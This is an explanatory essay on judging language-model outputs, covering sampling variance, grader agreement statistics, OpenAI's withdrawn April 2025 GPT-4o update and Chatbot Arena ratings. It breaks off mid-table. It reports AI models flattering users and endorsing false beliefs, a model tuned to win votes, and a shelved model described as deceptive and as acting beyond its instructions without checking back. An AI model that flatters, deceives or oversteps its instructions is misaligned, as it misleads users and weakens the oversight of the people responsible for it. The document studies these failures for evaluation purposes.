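# Judging Language-Model Outputs by User Engagement, Expert Review and Other Models

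## What makes varying outputs hard to judge

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies have built these models into customer service desks, tutoring programs and coding tools, and they keep changing these products by switching to a newer model or rewording the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. After each change, someone has to decide whether the product got better. With ordinary software, a programmer can settle this with a test, by running the program on an input and comparing the result with the output specified in advance.

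Varying outputs are hard to judge for two reasons, which people often confuse. Suppose a customer tells a shop that her kettle arrived three weeks late with a cracked lid, and asks for her money back. The shop's model drafts a reply three times. The first draft apologises and refunds her in full, the second offers a new lid and asks for a photograph, and the third grants the refund but blames a courier strike that never happened. The first difficulty is that the output is non-deterministic, meaning it can differ each time the model receives the same input, so a single test run shows only one of the replies that customers may get. The second is that nobody at the shop could have written down the correct reply beforehand. The refund and the new lid may both be acceptable. The false claim about a strike is not, but whoever wrote the test would have had to foresee it.

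Outputs can vary, and there may be no single correct answer to compare them with, but either difficulty can occur without the other. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Evaluation best practices*, a model sorts customers' messages under labels such as order status, return policy or technical issue. The label may vary from run to run, but there is a right one, so counting errors is enough. A shop that sent every customer the same reply would have no variation, but it still would not know whether the reply was any good. *Introducing AI Evals*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, describes the same problem with an app that writes company mottos, since there is no single correct punchy motto. Statistical methods handle variation fairly well, but outputs with no single correct answer need a judge, and judges also vary and make mistakes.

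### Why outputs vary

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature T before converting it, so the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where z is the score. With two candidate tokens scored 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

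Outputs can still vary with random sampling switched off. Computers round numbers to a limited count of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders produces two different results in a common 16-bit number format. They then ran four small models without random sampling, under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied across the twelve set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The spread vanished with 32-bit arithmetic. The variation arises when two candidate words are almost equally probable, because a small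 rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so it picked "have" instead. Everything after that word then follows a different path. The two models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how much text the model writes.

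A developer who rents a model over the internet does not control the batch, the group of requests the server processes together. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that rented models' outputs vary even without sampling mainly because the batch size changes with the server's load.

Providers also change what they serve. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models, and tracked the probabilities of the first token returned. In a little over four months they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. A change can also occur without a new model.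 Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using prompts on which two tokens almost tie. The output for such a prompt is sensitive to very small changes in the model, so a user can repeat a few of these prompts and watch for a shift.

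Testers can average out the variation from random sampling, and most of the variation from rounding, by repeating a prompt. Repetition can't correct for an unannounced update, because tests run before the update measured a different product.

### Who can judge an output

User behaviour, expert review and model judges are the three sources of judgement that developers draw on.

User behaviour is what people do once they have the output. An engagement metric is a number taken from that behaviour or from quick reactions, such as return visits, session length or thumbs-up clicks. The product records most of these anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra effort. However, comparing two versions means giving some customers the worse one, and small differences take a great many conversations to detect. Comparing this month's numbers with last month's will mislead if the season or the customers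 changed too. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning live users or conversations to two versions and comparing the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance must come from the version itself.

Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs*, written when LLM products were new, describes how its teams stage these experiments. They first load a new feature without showing it to anyone, to see whether the system can handle it. For later changes, they may run a "shadow" experiment, in which both versions answer the same live message but the customer sees only the old version's answer. This measures cost, speed and blocked replies, but not how customers react to the new answers. The team then runs a controlled rollout and watches guardrail metrics, which are numbers that should not get worse, so that a gain elsewhere does not hide harm. Releasing a change in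 stages, from staff to a small share of users to everyone, with a check at each stage, is called tiered deployment. Microsoft acknowledges that few people click thumbs-up and that those who do are not representative of the rest.

Expert reviewers are people with professional skill in the task, including senior staff who would have to approve the work. They read the reply itself and may catch the invented courier strike, which the customer would probably believe. OpenAI rates human judgement as the highest in quality, but slow and expensive, and notes that experts disagree with one another.

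A model judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare the outputs of another model. It too works from the text of the reply, and each grade takes one more model call, so it is practical to grade every draft after every change. It has no access to the customer's reaction, and it has its own biases, for instance towards longer answers.

Experts and model judges can grade each output separately against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For the kettle, the criteria might be that the reply identifies the order, says what the customer will receive and when, and states only facts found in the shop's records. In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead picks the better of two replies without scoring either. Comparing is easier than scoring, and OpenAI recommends it for model judges, but it doesn't show whether the better reply was good enough to send.

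### More prompts or more samples

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on n different complaints, collects k replies to each, and grades every reply 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The average is the pass rate. How far could it have landed from the true rate by luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the luck in two. Between-prompt variance, B, reflects the fact that some complaints are harder than others, so that a different draw of complaints would have given a different average. Within-prompt variance, W, reflects the model's different replies to the same complaint. If the complaints are independent of each other,

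variance of the average = B/n + W/(nk)

and the square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the miss.

In a worked example, Miller assumes that the chance of a pass is spread evenly across complaints, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, and the standard errors are as follows.

| Complaints | Replies to each | Replies to grade | Standard error |
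|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 3.7 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 2.9 points |

With 300 gradings, using new complaints clearly beats repeating replies to the same ones. The last row shows that a hundred complaints, however many times each is answered, do no better than three hundred answered once. When the number of gradings is fixed, nk and the formula's second term are fixed too, so only a larger n can reduce the error, by shrinking the first term. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and a tester who asked each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one who used the same budget well.

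The new complaints have to differ from the old ones in more than wording. Ten complaints reworded thirty times each are closer to ten prompts than to three hundred. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error.

Repeated sampling is more useful when prompts are scarce because a specialist has to write each one, or when the tester cares only about these particular prompts. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. For the fixed set, the between-prompt variance drops out and only the model's inconsistency remains. Repeated sampling also helps when comparing two versions of an assistant on the same complaints, which is usually what a shop wants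 to do. Hard complaints lower both versions' scores, so much of the between-prompt variance cancels in the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models this way and found that within-prompt noise was typically the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. Comparing them problem by problem cut that to 8, and also averaging repeated answers cut it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tasks with checkable answers, so it is unknown whether complaint replies behave the same way. A developer who samples each complaint only once also cannot tell a hard complaint from an erratic assistant, and may never see the courier strike come up.

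Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation. On true-or-false questions at temperature zero, the model always gets right a question it used to get right 70% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 30% of the time. In his example, the variance within questions (W) falls to zero, while the variance between questions (B) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single sample is unchanged, but repeated sampling can no longer reduce it. The test also no longer measures the assistant that customers use.

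The formula so far treats every grade as correct. When a model does the grading, there is another source of error, because a particular judge may favour a particular assistant's style. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) adds a term for this error, which shrinks with more judges but not with more complaints. The term can be large. When Messing had three model judges rate 141 answers for safety, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreement about particular answers for another 17%. A judge who is harsh on everyone has little effect on a comparison, so *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating with language models, separates such differences in severity from disagreements that reorder the answers, which do matter. Anand found that pairwise comparison nearly eliminates the extra term but introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to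 favour an output because it comes first or second.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Without an answer key, people usually check a grader against another grader. The obvious measure is the share of outputs on which the two agree, but it makes them look more consistent than they are. If two graders each pass 90% of replies and agree on 85%, then out of 200 replies they both pass 165, both fail 5 and disagree on 30. Each grader fails 20 replies, but only 5 of those are the same.

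| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| First grader fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two people who never read the replies and passed 90% of them at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would supply:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

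Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Despite the 85% agreement, the table shows that the second grader failed only 5 of the 20 replies that the first grader failed, compared with the 2 expected by chance. If the same two graders had each passed half the replies and still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70. So kappas from test sets with very different pass rates are hard to compare, and a low kappa may partly reflect how rare failures are.

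Raw agreement and kappa are also comparable only if they cover the same outputs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges against human verdicts on pairs of answers and reports that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points. The best judge had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement cannot explain that whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if the three verdicts (first better, second better, tie) were equally common. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest.

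High agreement still would not show that the graders are right. A grader is reliable if it gives the same output the same verdict each time, and valid if the verdict measures what the tester cares about. A program that scored complaint replies by word count would be perfectly reliable but not valid. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself on repeated runs at a rate of 0.992, the highest of any judge they tested for this. Yet it favoured answers in one position so strongly that the share of wins was 19 points away from an even split. Reliability can also be measured wrongly. In Anand's first attempt, the judges looked perfectly consistent because a server between him and the models was storing their earlier answers and sending them back.

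Averaging over more replies reduces the noise in unreliable grades but does not fix an invalid measure. Engagement metrics become very steady with enough traffic, but a customer who writes back three times because nobody has refunded her kettle still adds to the count of return visits. Expert verdicts vary more but are usually closer to what the shop wants to know, which is why OpenAI tells developers to check automated scores against human ones. Somebody still has to decide what the experts should look for. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a worked example that starts without any established ground truth, has developers build the test set step by step with people who know the trade. Passing such a test shows that a model judge agrees with those people, so if they care more about saving refunds than about keeping customers, its grades will reflect the same priority.

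## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: live test results against expert testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI had released the new version because a live test favoured it, even though some of the company's expert testers disliked it. A model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest is called sycophancy.

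Two detailed accounts of the update exist. OpenAI reviewed its own mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) covered the update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How the update reached the public

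OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each one combined many small changes to the model's training. The last stage of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

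A finished candidate then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | How OpenAI ran it | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Experienced model designers talked with the model at length, in what staff called "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
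| Safety tests | Mostly tests of harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users | Users liked the update |

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the April update, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of daily and weekly returns had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a "vibe check" of HH. A member of the team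 said that HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", in the words of its review, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

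The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG anyway to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The A/B test presumably compared HH with GG, the version then in use, so it could at best have measured how much more HH flattered people, and would have missed any flattery common to both.

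### How clearly the testers raised sycophancy

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article gives no date for the channel but places its creation before the launch decision.

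Both accounts could be true. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and a Slack discussion is not a formal finding in a test report. Testers assigned to assess tone might also have described flattery as an odd tone. The Times's account is more specific, and OpenAI's careful wording does not rule it out. Outsiders can't settle the question without the testers' own notes.

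The difference affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If the testers had only a vague unease, the company lacked a test that could have provided evidence for it. If they had named the fault, the decision-makers knew of the objection and discounted it, and a new test would help only if a bad result could stop a launch.

### Why the live test missed the fault

The April update introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also reward agreement. In its early assessment, the company said that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. Changes to the chatbot's memory and to the freshness of its data may have contributed. According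 to the Times, the teams that examined HH afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks a chatbot for advice. One answer explains how to claim a refund. Another explains it less well but tells her that she has been extraordinarily patient and that the shop ought to be ashamed. If people in her position are slightly more likely to click thumbs-up on the flattering answer, training on those clicks will produce more answers like it. The A/B test also counts clicks, so the model trained on them does well.

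A simple equation shows the problem. Let q be how much an answer helps, s how much it flatters, and b the extra approval that each unit of flattery brings. The approval that users express is then q + bs, and the live test measures the change between the two versions:

change in approval = change in q + b × (change in s)

If an update's reduced helpfulness lowers a test score by 1 point and its flattery raises it by 3, the score rises by 2. Test designers can separate the two effects only if they measure flattery on its own or find a measure of helpfulness that flattery doesn't raise. OpenAI's A/B test used other measures besides clicks, including usage patterns. Those would have been an independent check only if flattery didn't make users more likely to return.

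A larger test would not have helped. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the answers they rate from the old version and 72% from the new one. With 2,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 200,000 for each, it is about 0.14 points, and chance can be ruled out. But the gain is still 2 points, and if flattery produced it, the larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new version is better.

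A longer test might have worked better. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. Users may tire of compliments after a month. But the complaints arrived within a weekend, which suggests that the kind of feedback mattered more than the length of the test. The A/B test mostly recorded clicks and visits, whereas after the launch people could post whole conversations and explain what annoyed them. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked HH either.

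### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

The explanation depends on users preferring flattery, which two research teams have since tested. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Participants were randomly assigned to one version and did not see the other, so the design resembles an A/B test.

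In the live conversations, the sycophantic version had these effects compared with the other one.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 8% higher |
| How right they had been in the conflict | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |

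Across the three experiments, the gain in rated quality ranged from 9% to 15%. So the people whom the model had made more sure of themselves, and less willing to repair the relationship, were also more satisfied with it. Whether the model's tone was friendly or neutral made no difference to how right people felt, which suggests that the effect came from the model taking their side rather than from its warmth.

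It is less certain how much of the gap comes from a liking for flattery. The preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for the live conversations. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. These were real conflicts of a deliberately ambiguous kind, and some of the participants had presumably behaved well. The experiment therefore compared automatic approval with automatic disapproval, and part of the difference may be annoyance at unfair criticism. There was no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. This objection applies less to the Reddit disputes, where the forum's readers agreed with the critical reply and participants still preferred the flattering one. All of these people stated an intention to return, but the experiments did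 not check whether they did.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at what users click. They searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could lead users to believe something false, adopt the model's moral judgments, or let the model make personal decisions for them. Examples include confirming that a user's colleagues are conspiring against him and writing every message a user sends to someone they are courting. Another model graded each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's, which is a fairly generous standard on such a short scale.

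The researchers applied this to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than the average conversation, whether they involved false beliefs, moral verdicts or decisions. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on the model's advice, or adopted its judgement, against their own values. The researchers explain that they often identified those cases by the users' regret. Users therefore rate a conversation down when they notice the harm, but have no reason to if they don't realise that a belief they adopted is false.

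These ratings come only from users who chose to click, and each one covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Still, the study of real clicks and the randomized study have different weaknesses, and both support the same conclusion.

Training on human preferences does not have to reproduce this bias in full. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the best answer from increasingly large sets using a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour and supplies a reward signal in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from larger sets made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so the preference model did not make the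 problem much worse, but it did not remove it either. This fits OpenAI's account that its primary reward signal limited sycophancy until clicks diluted that signal.

### What release in stages can catch

In a tiered deployment, the number of people at each stage determines how rare a failure that stage can rule out. Suppose a fraction p of users would meet some failure, and n users try the model without meeting it. If the users are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

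(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so many problems could occur without exceeding the bound.

| Users with no failure | Upper bound on the rate | The same rate among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 million people |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150,000 people |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,500 people |

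A trial with no failures among a hundred staff is thus compatible with a failure that would affect 15 million people, which is a good reason to enlarge the audience step by step. But the bound holds only if the trial users resemble everyone else and if somebody would recognise the failure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so a clean result would have been little evidence that the update did not cause it.

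Later that year the company did check, and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the formula, a trial needs about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Finding one would not show that the update was responsible, because some users would show these signs with either version. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, a company would need roughly 34,000 users on each version, and a person or a model would have to read their conversations.

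Sycophancy in HH, by contrast, was common. If three answers in ten flatter the user, a tester who reads ten answers has a 97% chance of seeing at least one that does, so a single tester would notice the problem in an afternoon. Most people in the A/B test probably saw it too, and they liked it. Adding users to a test helps catch rare failures, but it doesn't help when most users see the failure and reward it.

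OpenAI also took the April release from a small test to all its users in two days, and monitored it closely over the weekend, when everyone already had the update. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but would have stopped HH only if the company had been watching a guardrail metric for flattery. Such a metric was feasible. Cheng and colleagues used a model judge to label answers to people's personal problems, and calculated the share of clear verdicts that endorsed the user's actions. The judge matched human readers well on explicit endorsement against explicit rejection, but not on subtler cases. By this measure, eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to the Times, Anthropic had had a test for sycophancy since 2022.

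### Return visits and expert impressions

Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This reasoning is sound for much of what people do with a chatbot. If the code doesn't run or the spreadsheet gives the wrong total, the user finds out and may try a competitor. Returning also takes more effort than clicking to rate an answer, and the figure covers all users, including the large majority who never rate one.

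The argument is weaker when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A woman who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister can't check the answer as she could check a total. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Return visits are therefore probably a decent measure of coding help but a poor one of personal advice, and a single figure for the whole product mixes the two. Very frequent use may even be a warning sign. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since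 lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

The testers were right about HH, but that alone does not show that OpenAI should have followed their advice, because OpenAI has not said how often they felt that something was off about an update that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad and the testers object to 90% of the bad ones. If they also object to half of the good ones, only one objection in six concerns a bad update. If they object to a tenth of the good ones, half of their objections do. A vibe check produces no tally from which to calculate this, and OpenAI says it depends on judgement and taste. The company's taste can differ from the public's. When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. The testers' record is also imperfect, since OpenAI had released GG a few weeks earlier and the Times mentions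 no objection to it.

OpenAI describes its choice as one between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have postponed the launch and measured what the testers had noticed. It could have had the existing and updated models answer the same few hundred personal questions, then asked reviewers to mark the more flattering answer in each pair without knowing which model wrote it. This would have taken little work compared with training the update. An expert's impression is a very good reason to test for a few more days, even though it is weak evidence for cancelling a launch.

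### What OpenAI changed

In its review, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds to block a launch. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception mostly to track progress. The new rule would apply even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which click data doesn't show, but they are likely to be keener on the product than most users. OpenAI later began replaying past conversations through new models before release as well.

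The commercial pressure remained in October 2025, when Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been due in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

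Behaviour did block a major launch, but OpenAI had better evidence this time because it could compare the new model's results with the old one's on tests built for the purpose. Its 2025 promise also covers a harder case, in which users like a model and the only objection is a tester's feeling that something is wrong.

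## Chatbot Arena: scoring models by users' votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can send a request to two language models at once and vote for the better answer. It began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group that first ran it, also made MT-Bench, in which a strong model grades the answers. The organisation that runs the site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

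*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena collects votes. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B or a tie, or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway it. By early 2024 the site had collected more than 240,000 votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that these votes agreed well with the judgements of expert raters.

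### From votes to ratings

A simple tally of wins would favour a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method also common in sports rankings. It gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site publishes these strengths as ratings, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If R is a model's rating, then

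P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

For a 70-point lead, 10^(−70/400) is about 0.67, so the probability is 1/1.67, or about 60%.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang calculate the ratings with a logistic regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote becomes a row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a record of which one won. The regression then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

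The fitted ratings also predict the results of contests that never took place. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A is about 140 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time. That prediction can fail if A is good at code and C at poetry, because the result then depends on what people ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated four models with different strengths while the requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. On the real site, 205 of the 243 public models the paper examined had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

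A rating becomes more precise as votes accumulate. For n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√n points, so 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10. In September 2026, *AI大模型周榜*, published by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed a margin of ±5 points for a model with 27,189 votes. The formula gives ±4 at the usual 95% level.

### How length and formatting sway votes

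Voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting, which can lift a model whose answers are no more correct than its rivals'. In August 2024 Li and colleagues introduced a correction called style control. They added four features of the answers to the regression: the length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, they take the difference between the two answers and divide it by the sum. A 520-token answer against a 500-token one thus scores 0.02, while a 40-token answer against a 20-token one scores 0.33. The regression becomes

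log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in headings) + …

and it estimates the γs together with the strengths. It can separate a long-winded model from a good one because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If models win more often on the prompts where their answer happens to be the longer one, the regression attributes those extra wins to length.

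Suppose model A is rated 70 points above model B and typically writes 300 tokens to B's 200, a length difference of 0.2. If a difference of 1 is worth 150 points in the regression, length accounts for 30 of the 70. The adjusted gap is 40 points, so A should win about 56% of votes between answers of equal length.

Length mattered most in the site's real votes, and formatting mattered much less. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

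The correction can go too far, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An answer with step-by-step reasoning is longer and also more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute to length what voters liked about the reasoning. Li and colleagues hoped to separate the two with randomised trials. The correction also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Flattery, which GPT-4o's users had rewarded, is harder to adjust for because it can't be counted as easily as headings.

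### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. It had entered a different version on Chatbot Arena, labelled Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons, added the downloadable version to the ranking and tightened its policy. A few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released version had no such tuning and was therefore "further down".

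A developer who chose Llama 4 because of its rating would have got a different model from the experimental version that was rated. More votes would only have measured the experimental version more precisely. Style control might have removed some of its advantage, if that came from length and formatting. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, and may well have liked the experimental version better. Only a rule about entries could fix the mismatch between the model entered and the model released. The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the ranking to models that are generally available to the public.

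### Picking the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many versions before the launch. Singh and colleagues collected random battles between January and March 2025 and traced 10 unreleased models to Google and 27 to Meta, with all of Meta's active in March. A company could test such variants under invented names and publish only the one that scored best.

Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,300, and each collects about 1,200 votes. Some will score above 1,300 and some below, with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten will on average score about 1,315, although it is no better than the others. In general,

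expected excess = standard error × e(N)

where e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Equal variants entered | e(N) | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 4,800 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
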